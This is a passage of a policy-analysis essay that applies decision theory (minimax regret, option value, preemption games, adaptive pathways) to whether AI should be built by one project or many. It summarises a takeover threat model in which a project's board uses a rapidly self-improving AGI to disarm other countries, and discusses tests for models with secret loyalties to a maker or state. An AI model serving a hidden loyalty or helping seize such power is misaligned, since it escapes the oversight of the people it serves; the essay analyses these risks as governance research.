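We can add a fourth policy, Full release, to the worked example. It requires developers to give everyone all their weights, methods and data. It scores 95 when abuse of power is the main danger, because nobody can keep a powerful system to themselves. It scores 5 when racing causes accidents, 20 when a rival mobilizes and 60 when progress slows.

| Policy | Racing causes accidents | Abuse of power | Rival mobilizes | Progress slows | Largest regret |
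|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 0 | 85 | 20 | 40 | 85 |
| Open competition | 55 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Licensed group | 30 | 60 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| Full release | 65 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 65 |

Adding full release makes open competition the winner, even though full release isn't chosen and none of the old scores changed. Full release raised the best available score for abuse of power from 65 to 95, which added 30 points to every other policy's regret in that scenario. Open competition now wins because it had no regret there before, so its regret rose only to 30.

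The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes him as saying that an undesirable option "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies". Savage agreed that it would be absurd to tell a butcher you will take a duck instead of a chicken because he has geese.

Economists call Chernoff's principle independence of irrelevant alternatives, a name it shares with one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow kept the list of options fixed and let people's preferences vary. His condition is that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Minimax regret also fails a version of this condition in which scenarios replace voters. If Full release stays on the list and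 its score for abuse of power rises from 85 to 95, the winner changes from the Licensed group to Open competition, even though the order of the policies does not change in any scenario. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because Arrow proved that no procedure based on rankings can meet all of his conditions when there are three or more options.

Defenders of minimax regret question whether Chernoff's principle is always reasonable. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing the aims, values or norms behind them. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner prefers chicken to steak until he learns that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, and then orders the steak, which is sensible if frog's legs are a sign of a good cook. *Econometrics For Decision Making* reports Manski's reply that breaking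 the principle matters only if it makes people worse off. When minimax regret selects a single policy, no other policy does at least as well in every case and better in some.

Sen's point helps only if the new option provides information about the others. If Full release scores 95 because someone has discovered a cheap way to expose abuses, the government should rescore the other policies too, since they might use the same method. But if the old scores are still right, people living under the Licensed group would be as well off as before. They seem to have no reason to prefer a different policy because of one that nobody will adopt. Mogensen and Thorstad likewise think that avoiding such effects should count for much more than a decision maker's wish not to look foolish afterward.

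The problem is worse when advocates write the list of options. Supporters of a national project could add their own extreme one, such as a world monopoly with no outside checks that scores 98, 5, 40 and 40 in the four scenarios.

| Policies on the list | Winner | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Single project, Licensed group | Single project | 25 |
| Open competition, Licensed group | Open competition | 25 |
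| Original three | Licensed group | 30 |
| Original three and Full release | Open competition | 55 |
| Original three and World monopoly | Single project | 55 |
| All five | Licensed group | 60 |

The Licensed group loses to either of its original rivals alone and wins only when both are on the list. Each extreme option helps the more moderate policy on its own side, and their effects cancel out when both extremes are present. An advocate can therefore help a moderate policy by persuading people that a more extreme one belongs on the list and would do extremely well in one scenario, even if nobody thinks the extreme one is wise. The Licensed group would still win if Full release scored below 90 for abuse of power.

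Adding a second version of the Single project with the same scores changes nothing, unlike under Starr's rule. Adding a policy that another one beats in every scenario also changes nothing, because it never sets the best score. A government can guard against additions that do change the result by finalizing the list before anyone scores it and by leaving out any policy it couldn't carry out. It can also remove policies one at a time and see whether the winner changes. The winner does change in the original example, so the Licensed group's victory there is weaker evidence than it appears from the gap between 30 and 55.

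### Comparing different kinds of loss

Minimax regret compares the sizes of losses in different scenarios, so unlike maximin, it requires equal gaps in the scores to mean equal differences in value. The Licensed group's regret of 30 could stand for a higher risk of extinction when racing causes accidents, a higher risk of dictatorship when power is the danger, and delayed medicines when progress slows. The rule treats all three as equally serious. If losses from accidents count double, the largest regrets are 55 for the Single project, 110 for Open competition and 60 for the Licensed group, so the Single project wins. If losses from slow progress count double instead, Open competition wins.

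Savage admitted that people often can't write such numbers down accurately and listed a few cases in which they don't have to. One is a venture that can only succeed or fail, so success can count as 1 and failure as 0. A government could treat AI policy this way by counting extinction and permanent dictatorship as failure and everything else as success. This avoids weighing one disaster against the other only by treating them as equally bad, and it leaves out lost benefits. Each policy's score would also be its probability of success, which brings back probabilities that people dispute.

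The rule also applies to extinction, even though nobody would be left to regret the choice, because regret is calculated in advance by comparing what each policy would achieve in each scenario. Savage preferred the word "loss" because "regret" sounds emotional and suggests that people eventually find out what they missed, which they usually don't. An extinction counts in full if another policy would have prevented it, and counts as zero regret if no listed policy could. That makes sense for choosing from the list, but it should also prompt people to look for better policies.

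Politicians also worry about blame, which is different from the regret that the rule measures. The two are easy to confuse, partly because, as Mogensen and Thorstad note, RAND's own researchers have recommended regret as a measure on the grounds that leaders want strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect. But blame depends on what the public can see and whom it holds responsible. The Single project and Open competition have the same largest regret, 55. Yet a minister who created a national project that a president then abused would probably get more blame than one who left competing companies alone until one of them caused an accident, because the second minister could point to the company. Delayed medicines might not lead to anyone losing their job, because few voters would know what they had missed. A minister who wanted to limit blame could therefore choose very differently from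 one who followed the rule.

### No-regret steps

Policy papers often recommend "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking in every scenario considered. For example, a city can benefit from repairing leaking water pipes however dry its climate becomes. A no-regret step only has to be better than not taking that step, while minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available. The closest idea in decision theory is dominance. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. Manski reports that decision theorists agree nobody should choose a dominated action.

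Suppose a public laboratory for testing AI models would add two points to every policy in every scenario. Building it is a no-regret step, but it leaves every regret in the first table unchanged, so it doesn't help decide between one project and many. A government could take a whole list of such steps for AI, like RAND's, and still face that choice.

A no-regret step can also have a large regret in Savage's sense. If the laboratory's inspectors could have added 20 points elsewhere in one scenario, its regret in that scenario would be 18. A policy with no regret in Savage's sense must be the best available in every scenario. Of the original three policies, Open competition comes closest, but it is far from the best when racing causes accidents.

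### A compromise between people who disagree

Savage also reinterprets the rule for a group that has to act together, with people taking the place of scenarios. This is perhaps the rule's most convincing use. For each policy, each member estimates how much expected value the group would lose by adopting it instead of that member's favorite. The group then chooses the policy whose largest estimated loss is smallest.

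Suppose two officials accept the scores in the worked example but disagree about how likely racing is to cause accidents. One says 10% and the other 70%, and both divide the remaining probability equally among the other scenarios.

| Policy | Loss according to the official at 10% | Loss according to the official at 70% | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Open competition | 0 | 27 | 27 |
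| Licensed group | 17 | 16 | 17 |

Under the Licensed group, each official gives up about the same number of points, which may make it seem fair. Either of the other policies would make one of them give up at least 27 points. Savage thought a group might accept such a compromise if the largest loss was small enough that nobody saw it as a serious mistake. A loss of 17 points out of 100 may be too large for that. If the officials' estimates were 30% and 50%, neither would see themselves as giving up more than eight points under the Licensed group.

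It is easier to accept that a choice depends on the list of options when a group is choosing. Savage thought it wouldn't be strange for a banquet committee that was about to agree on chicken to settle on duck after hearing that goose was available. A new option can change how much each side feels it is giving up, even if nobody expects the group to choose that option, which also gives each side a reason to make extreme demands.

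Savage criticized the group rule as undemocratic, because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference. If 99 officials put the chance that racing would cause accidents at 10% and one put it at 70%, the Licensed group would still win. The rule also rewards lying. If the official at 70% claimed to be certain that racing would cause accidents, the largest losses would be 29 for the Single project, 55 for Open competition and 30 for the Licensed group, and the Single project would win. The other official could make the Licensed group win again by claiming that there was no chance of accidents. The rule also assumes that everyone shares the same values and disagrees only about probabilities. People who argue about AI often disagree about how bad a dictatorship would be compared with an accident, so they would have to agree on the scores first.

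Evidence can greatly reduce what each side expects to lose by compromising, without changing anybody's mind. In another of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against it. They must place one joint bet on the result. If they agree to look at 1,001 random ballots and bet with the majority, each believes there is only about a 0.08% chance of losing, compared with 50% if they toss a coin. They can agree on the test because each expects it to favor his side. Supporters of one AI project and supporters of many would need a test that both sides trusted before they knew the result, and the danger of a race or a monopoly is much harder to measure than a vote. Savage also expected that one of the two men would probably want to break the agreement after seeing the sample.

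## Keeping the ability to change course

In Savage's example, inspecting the ladder was useful because the result came before anyone had to climb. A government choosing between one AI project and many will probably learn the most important facts only after it has chosen. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret, as applied so far, all treat the choice as permanent. If the government can change its mind later, it also needs to know how hard each policy would be to undo.

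### What waiting is worth

Two papers published in 1974 explained why an irreversible step needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. One was by the French economist Claude Henry. The other was *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Arrow and Fisher, who called the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value."

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that somebody could clear for farmland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing it is worth 50 now and 100 later. Leaving it standing is worth 20 now. Later it will be worth 200 if scientists find something valuable there and 20 if they don't, with equal chances. The owner can clear it, promise to preserve it forever, or wait:

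clear now = 50 + 100 = 150

preserve forever = 20 + (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20) = 130

wait, then decide = 20 + (0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100) = 170

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the owner compares the first two figures and clears the forest. Waiting is better than either permanent choice because the owner will keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if not. The quasi-option value is 20, the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two. This value doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, since the calculation uses expected values.

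Business investments have the same structure, as the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs 900 and earns 100 a year at today's prices. Next year the price will change for good, and the factory will earn either 150 or 50 a year, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of 200. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, and that plan is worth 341 today. Economists call this flexibility a real option. Dixit and Pindyck count the lost option as part of the cost of building, so the factory's true cost today is 1,241, which is more than the 1,100 it can expect to earn.

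Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the forest and factory models are formally equivalent. In both, the option value is

E[max(value if developed, value if preserved)] − max(E[value if developed], E[value if preserved])

where E means the expected value, seen from today, of what happens later. The first term is the value of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the value of choosing before. The difference is never negative, because the owner can always ignore the new information. For the forest it is 150 − 110 = 40, double the figure above. Fisher's formula measures what the information is worth to someone who has already decided not to clear today, whereas the OECD's measure also counts what that person gives up by not clearing. The two agree when preserving the forest forever looks at least as good as clearing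 it now.

Waiting has extra value only if the facts will eventually become clear, and that value also depends on how people learn them. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. People will learn some facts about AI in the same way, such as how fast it improves. But nobody can find out whether an expert board would stand up to a president until a project has such a board. When people learn mainly by acting, they can have good reason to act early, preferably on a small scale.

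In climate policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. People who want to postpone cutting emissions point out that money spent on the cuts can't be recovered, but the warming that happens during the delay may be permanent too. AI policy has a similar problem, because neither centralized nor distributed development keeps every option open. A government that leaves many developers alone while it studies the problem may seem to be waiting, but those developers can release model weights every month, and released weights can't be recalled.

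Estimates of how much it is worth to keep options open vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value, the benefit of waiting for more information before making an irreversible choice, mattered much less than factors such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing early came to more than three-quarters of what they would pay for the cleanup. A government therefore can't assume that flexibility outweighs everything else.

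### Which arrangement is easier to undo

A government could probably merge several companies more easily than it could break up a monopoly it had come to depend on. A national project would employ many of the best researchers, control most of the chips and classify its work. After a few years, there might be no company able to take over, and the officials with the power to end the project would be the ones who benefited most from it.

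Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a project's power could become permanent. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will obey, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If the AI improved itself very quickly, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country before anyone could stop it. The board could still choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought doesn't know how fast or concentrated such an intelligence explosion would be, and argues only that nobody can rule out an extreme one.

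A private company would be the least likely to become an accidental world government, because its own government could stop it, whereas nobody at home has that power over a project the government runs itself. Forethought still thinks this risk is a reason for governments to lead the first project, preferably several democracies together. Company boards were never designed to hold political power, and Forethought expects a government to seize a successful private project anyway, in a hurry and without its allies. This argument favors shared public control rather than control by one state, but it doesn't show that a public project would be easy to dissolve.

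Distributed development has its own irreversible steps. Nobody can recall released weights or know-how that has already spread. Once dozens of companies understand a training method, merging the American ones won't take that knowledge away from the others. A single project is also easier to halt, since one authority can order one group of data centers to stop. To halt many developers, a government has to find them all and make sure each one complies.

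A single project better preserves the government's option to pause AI development later, but starting with many developers is safer if the government might need to take power away from whoever controls AI.

Whether a government can centralize later also depends on what kind of distributed development it starts with. Three companies that keep their weights closed could still merge next year with most of their secrets intact. Every release of a strong open model permanently reduces what a merger could achieve, although the loss is limited because a model released in 2026 may matter little beside the models of 2028. A government that wants to keep the option of centralizing should therefore worry more about what companies publish than about how many there are.

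AI 2040's *Plan A* would have companies publish all their research, after which no government could put that knowledge back under the control of one project. In exchange, joint control of the chips would keep a pause possible until 2040, so buying time doesn't require a single project.

### The worked example in two stages

Suppose the chance that racing causes accidents is 41%, and the other three scenarios are equally likely. If the choice is permanent, the Single project and Open competition both have an expected score of about 46. Suppose instead that the government learns after two years which scenario it is in and can then try to switch. A successful switch lowers the score by 10 points because of the disruption, while a failed attempt doesn't affect the score but leaves the old policy in place. Merging competing companies works 80% of the time, and dissolving the Single project works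 30%.

A government that starts with Open competition will try to merge the companies only if racing turns out to be the main danger:

if racing causes accidents = 0.8 × (70 − 10) + 0.2 × 15 = 51

in the other scenarios = 68.3 on average, with no switch

expected score = 0.41 × 51 + 0.59 × 68.3 = about 61

A government that starts with the Single project will keep it if racing is the main danger and otherwise try to dissolve it:

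if racing causes accidents = 70, with no switch

in the other scenarios = 0.3 × (68.3 − 10) + 0.7 × 30 = 38.5 on average

expected score = 0.41 × 70 + 0.59 × 38.5 = about 51

Open competition now leads by ten points instead of tying, although none of the scores in the original table changed. The order reverses if merging works less than about 27% of the time. The chance to switch adds 18.5 points times the success rate of merging to Open competition, and 16.7 points times the success rate of dissolving to the other policy. The multipliers are close, so at this probability the better starting point is nearly always the policy that is easier to undo.

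A government might also start with the Licensed group, which is between centralized and distributed development, and hope to move toward either one once it knows more.

| Starting policy | Expected score if permanent | Expected score with a chance to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Single project | 46 | 51 |
| Open competition | 46 | 61 |
| Licensed group, if switches work 80% of the time and cost 10 | 44 | 57 |
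| Licensed group, if switches work 90% of the time and cost 5 | 44 | 62 |

The Licensed group is the best choice only if its existing inspectors, licenses and legal powers make the next move easier and more reliable; starting in the middle isn't enough. That seems plausible for tightening the rules, since a regulator knows where the chips are and who is training what. It is less clear for loosening them, because the licensed companies would lobby to keep newcomers out. If switching in any direction were effortless and always worked, every starting point would be worth 69.

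Reversibility also helps when experts can only put the probability of accidents between 30% and 50%. That range couldn't settle a choice between permanent policies, because their break-even point is 41%. With the switching chances used here, the break-even point rises to 61%, so Open competition is better across the whole range. If merging worked 30% of the time and dissolving 80%, the break-even point would be about 27%, and the Single project would be better throughout.

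People who disagree about the danger of racing would then have to argue about whether mergers or break-ups are more likely to succeed. They could at least study that question by looking at which laws would apply, how long past mergers and break-ups took, and who could block new ones. The 80% and 30% figures are invented, like the rest, and someone who thinks open models have already spread too far for a merger to help would put the 80% much lower.

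### Time limits in a project's founding terms

The founders of a central project could make it easier to undo by giving its original terms an expiry date. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which sets out the plan modeled on Intelsat, includes a draft treaty that does this. Members must agree on permanent terms to replace the interim ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, and an expert committee can decide whether AGI has arrived. Forethought proposes interim terms because it thinks designing a good government for a world with superintelligence is very hard, and people will do it better after more thought and with help from AI.

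The model for this clause worked well. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States got a quick agreement on favorable terms in 1964 by promising to renegotiate them later. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share at or above 50.5%. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40%, made it easier to set up regional satellite systems, and removed the American company COMSAT as Intelsat's manager. Intelsat kept its near-monopoly for over a decade before competition eroded it, and it became a private company in 2001.

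This shows that a dominant founder can give up control on schedule. But the United States couldn't use its satellites to get out of the agreement, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. In an AI project, the allies' main leverage is the equipment and chips they supply, and a project with superintelligence might soon be able to do without those supplies.

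The five-year limit is therefore a weak safeguard against the outcome that worries Forethought most. If an intelligence explosion took one year, the project could dominate the world four years before its members had to renegotiate. A deadline before AGI would make members renegotiate while they could still withhold something the project needed, but it might also reopen every argument about votes and money at the most dangerous moment of a race.

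A deadline also needs a consequence. Under Forethought's plan, two-thirds of the founding countries have to agree before anyone can decrypt the model weights. The treaty could make that permission lapse on the deadline, so that a project without new terms would lose access to its own models. This would work only if nobody had kept a decrypted copy. Congress could authorize a purely national project and its budget for a few years at a time, but at each renewal vote, supporters would warn that China would win if Congress said no.

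### Freedom of Action and Rideout

RAND has proposed making flexibility the main aim of American AI strategy. Its September 2026 paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, calls this approach Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes it. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) The strategy is meant to preserve the country's ability to secure a geopolitical advantage while making sure that humanity survives "with agency", and it has four parts:

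1. Build a healthy relationship between people and AI, by paying for safety research, sharing the benefits, protecting people's control over their own lives, preparing society for disruption and changing the incentives of AI developers.
2. Build a security system for AI, with tools for finding out what the most advanced systems can do at home and abroad and who has the computing power to run them. It would also include technology for verifying international agreements, and officials who know how to regulate AI.
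3. Overhaul the national security institutions so that they can use AI and cope with the changes it brings.
4. Help citizens, companies and governments respond, through better information, useful applications, wider knowledge of AI and emergency plans that are ready before a crisis.

RAND wants these measures because it can't tell which of seven broader strategies the United States will need. It sorts the seven into three families. The last column of the table is an inference from RAND's descriptions.

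| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do | Who would build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programs | One American project or several American companies |
| Coexistence | Co-Development | Lead a consortium, including China, that builds safe superintelligence with pooled computing power and shared governance | One international project |
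| Coexistence | Preparedness | Coordinate informally through voluntary commitments, phased releases, independent testing and incident reports | Many developers |
| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set thresholds, with verification | Nobody |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own frontier development and prevent or destroy foreign programs | Nobody, if it works |
| Denial | Continuity of Society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that could survive AI-enabled attacks, after everything else has failed | Outside American control |
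| Acceleration | Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful | Many developers |

Five uncertainties determine which of these strategies makes sense.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time, build defenses and become more resilient | The case for acceleration gets stronger |
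| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying advanced AI looks better | Restrain or suppress it, or protect civilization in other ways |
| Can countries cooperate to hold AI back? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Acting alone may be sensible, if the United States can stay ahead | Nobody can use AI to dictate terms to the world |
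| Can technology controls suppress AI programs at home or abroad? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead while the United States holds back |

The choice between one AI project and many depends on whether one country can gain a decisive advantage and whether countries can cooperate. A national project looks best in the first case, and a joint project with China looks best in the second. If neither is possible, centralizing has much less to offer. A Freedom of Action strategy could begin with one project or many, because its four parts mostly add knowledge and capacity that any later policy would use. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, had already argued for something close to the strategy's first two parts, a healthy human-AI ecosystem and a global security architecture stable enough for people to build one.

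The worked example gives a rough idea of what such preparations are worth. If better inspection and emergency planning raised the chance of dissolving a Single project from 30% to 50%, the value of starting with that project would rise by about three points. Raising the chance of a successful merger from 80% to 90% would add about two points to the value of Open competition.

However, no government can keep all seven strategies equally available. Acceleration spreads the chips and know-how that a Moratorium would later have to control. Openly preparing to destroy foreign programs would make China less willing to join a consortium. A government that tries to keep every option open will therefore still weaken some of them, and may not notice.

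Clark thinks the main lesson is that the United States needs to spend a lot even if it mainly wants to preserve its options. Clark thinks current American policy looks mostly like Acceleration, which is like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes or seatbelts.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, also aims to give leaders as many long-term options as possible. It does this by preparing the country to withstand whatever happens, including a rival's success, while Freedom of Action prepares it to adopt very different strategies. Rideout draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it aims to deter conflicts that AI might set off. The two strategies overlap a good deal, since a country that can absorb a shock has more time to decide what to do next. Rideout relies less on the government's judgment,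 because it doesn't depend on recognizing the right moment to switch.

### When the evidence comes too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty with changing course, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and industries depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct, since nobody can count on foreseeing the mistakes.

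The worked example avoided the dilemma by assuming that the truth becomes known after two years and that nothing irreparable happens before then. Suppose instead that, when racing is the main danger, the disastrous accident happens within those two years half of the time. A merger could then help only in the other half. Starting with Open competition would be worth about 54 rather than 61, which is still more than the Single project's 51. It would be worth less than the Single project if the accident came first about two-thirds of the time. But the Single project has the same weakness, because a president could take control of it within the two years. If early disasters reduced the chance of switching by the same proportion for both, Open competition would still be worth more.

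The evidence might also be misleading. If it was right only 80% of the time, starting with Open competition would again be worth about 54, because the government would sometimes merge the companies by mistake. If it was right less than about 61% of the time, the government would do better to ignore it. A serious accident with an AI system might come from racing, or from one company that would have been careless anyway, and supporters of each policy would explain it differently. Agreeing beforehand on what will count as evidence should help.

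Options also cost money and expire. In the example, the ability to merge the companies later is worth about 15 points to a government that starts with Open competition, so the government shouldn't give up more than that to keep it. The ability to dissolve the Single project is worth only about five. An option to merge could lose value quickly as open models improve, researchers move abroad and other countries build data centers. If the chance of a successful merger fell by 20 percentage points each year after the second, a government that waited five years would have a 20% chance of success and would have done better to start with the Single project.

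Preparing to centralize could also cause centralization. A government that wants to be able to merge AI companies needs a legal plan, an office to carry it out and probably a secure site. The office's staff will tend to think it is time to merge the companies. Companies may start working more closely with the government to secure a good position in the merged project, and China may respond to the preparations as if they were the project itself.

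If these pressures create a 15% chance of an unnecessary merger, the value of starting with Open competition falls from 61 to 57. Even with the preparations, Open competition would keep its lead until that chance reached about a third. A government could reduce the chance by requiring a vote in Congress before any merger, though this would also slow a necessary one.

### When a rival can move first

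The owner of the forest could wait because nobody else was about to clear it. Countries building AI have rivals, who can remove an option by acting first. If other countries think the first AGI project will become a world government, Forethought expects them to take drastic steps, including stealing the project's weights, cutting corners on safety in their own projects, and attacking its data centers. The mere prospect of a central project could therefore shorten the time its founders have to change their minds.

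Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme case in which pre-emption destroys the value of waiting. Two countries are close to AGI, and each can deploy it or let the other go first. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a benefit V, of which the other country gets a share S, usually close to zero. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. Then

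deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy first = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. In an invented example where π is 50%, V is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and S is zero, a country expects −60 if it deploys first and −100 if it lets its rival go first. It therefore deploys first, even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the figures would be −960 and −1,000, and deploying first would still be better by 40.

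A country in this model prefers to deploy first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 20 here. Deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 220. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens the region because it raises only the upper threshold.

Things get worse when a country believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. With the same losses at stake, it would deploy first even if the AI were worthless, because it would expect to lose 90 instead of 120. Greater fear of a catastrophe would make it more eager to go first.

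If Tan is right, new evidence won't make countries more cautious, even if it comes from a limited disaster, the "warning shot" that many people expect to persuade governments to slow down. In the model, a warning shot only raises everyone's estimate of D. This doesn't affect a country's decision unless it trusts its own safety more than its rival's, in which case it speeds up. A warning shot would help only if governments responded by changing what they stood to gain or lose.

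The result depends on Tan's strong assumption that the rival will accelerate once the race is under way. Tan therefore compares only deploying first with letting the rival deploy, and leaves out the possibility that both hold back. In the example, that would give each country zero, much better than −60. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma model, countries choose their pace before the race is under way, and a large enough shared danger can keep both cautious. Waiting therefore has value as long as each side believes the other might wait too. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accordingly recommends mutual restraint and assurance rather than threats of preventive war.

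If inspections show a country that its rival is years away from AGI, it has no reason to hurry. But Tan expects inspections to become destabilizing when AGI is close, because a country that sees its rival about to build it may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

Tan proposes two other remedies. Each country could post a large deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a deposit of 100 would raise the point at which countries deploy from 20 to 120. Somebody would have to hold the money, though, and neither the United States nor China is likely to trust anyone else with it.

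The other remedy is to share the benefits. The loser would have to get about 48% of them for the countries to wait as long as would be best for them jointly. Forethought's plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing. Even if the rival got all of that, the point at which countries deploy would rise only from 20 to 25.

Merging a country's AI companies would remove this pressure among them but not the pressure from abroad. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. If the strongest foreign rival is that far behind, a single American project could wait roughly seven months fairly safely.

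Rideout could lengthen that time if it made coming second less frightening. Defenses could do this by letting a country keep its independence after a rival had succeeded. In the example, if that independence were worth more than 80, letting the rival go first would become the better choice. Defenses that only reduced the damage from a runaway AI would not affect the choice, because they would help both countries equally, whoever had built it, just as the catastrophe itself would harm both equally.

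## Assembling a policy and deciding when to revise it

A government that can't settle the choice between one AI project and many can still adopt measures that would help under either arrangement, and agree in advance what evidence would make it centralize further or loosen its control. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) takes a similar approach to American strategy as a whole, comparing six model strategies and ending with several no-regret steps as foundations for a comprehensive one. In Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson also recommend work that would be useful however many projects there are, such as developing reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties in AI systems and researching better information security.

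Outside audits, records of who has computing power, and shared incident reports also help whether AI development is centralized or distributed. But a measure that helps in both cases can still favor one arrangement over the other.

### Measures for one project or many

Stronger security would help both a single project and several competing companies, but its cost favors centralization. Suppose every frontier developer has to spend $300 million a year on security. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $30 billion and 30% for one that earns $1 billion, so the smaller company may have to close or sell itself to the larger one. To reduce this pressure, a government could apply the strictest rules only to the most capable models and pay for research that makes strong security cheaper. It would also have to specify whether developers may still publish their models' weights, because a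 rule against letting weights leak could otherwise end open-weight development without a vote on whether to end it.

In the worked example, suppose heavy security rules add 10 points to every policy's score when a rival mobilizes, but take 15 from Open competition when progress slows because newcomers can't afford to comply. The Single project then overtakes Open competition when the probability of accidents reaches 38%, instead of 41%. Someone who puts that probability at 40% would switch from Open competition to the Single project because of rules that everybody had called neutral.

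Audits also have a large fixed cost. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that they could become too expensive for small developers and wants audit requirements to match the risk. Desai heads a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from their wider use, but the point about cost doesn't depend on that.

A register of large data centers and training runs would help officials find a dangerous run whether one project or ten are training models. Officials could also use it to identify what to take over if they wanted to merge the companies, which would make a later merger easier and more tempting. An independent agency could keep the register and release it for purposes other than finding dangerous runs only with a court's permission.

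Tests for secret loyalties check whether a model covertly serves its maker, a politician or a foreign state. A single project would have no competitors to test its models, so it would have to let outsiders examine its weights and training records. A testing requirement would favor the government's own project if it exempted models built for the military or the intelligence agencies. Private developers would then face the tests and the government's project would not, although a hidden loyalty there could do the most harm.

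Shared incident reports would have been useful in 2026, when Google kept quiet for months about its models' break-ins. But a full account of an incident can show rivals, including foreign ones, how a developer trains its models. Published safety research can also help rivals, since a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Developers could report incidents within days to a confidential clearinghouse, which would immediately warn other developers about the fault and publish a fuller account later. If development were centralized in a single project, its staff would need a legal right to report, because no competitor's disclosure would prompt their managers to search the records.

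Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems more accident-prone. A country's benefit after accident losses is therefore what matters. Suppose a leader gains 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to accidents, while a rival that starts two years later gains the same and loses only 20. After t years the leader has 60t and the rival has 80(t − 2), so the rival catches up after eight years.

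The leader might use those eight years to make its dominance permanent, and then resilience wouldn't protect the rival. Resilience also strengthens the case for many developers, because it reduces the harm from accidents, which is the main objection to Open competition. It does less to address the danger of concentrated power, since a power grid that recovers quickly doesn't make a country safer from its own government.

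### Planning in pathways

None of these measures determines how many projects there should be, and the right number may change. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* advises national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans to events. Water planners have a method for this, called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues, one of them Warren Walker, published it in 2013. In outline, planners

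1. set their objectives and work out the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting them, which Haasnoot and colleagues call an adaptation tipping point;
2. do the same for each action that could replace or supplement the present policy;
3. draw the possible sequences on a map like that of a metro, with stations where they can change lines and terminals where an action stops working;
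4. choose a first action that leaves good lines open, and prepare the later ones;
5. choose signposts to watch, set a trigger for each, and keep monitoring.

Planners who work this way don't have to forecast dates, because a dike that fails once the sea has risen 50 centimeters will fail at that height whether the rise takes 30 years or 90.

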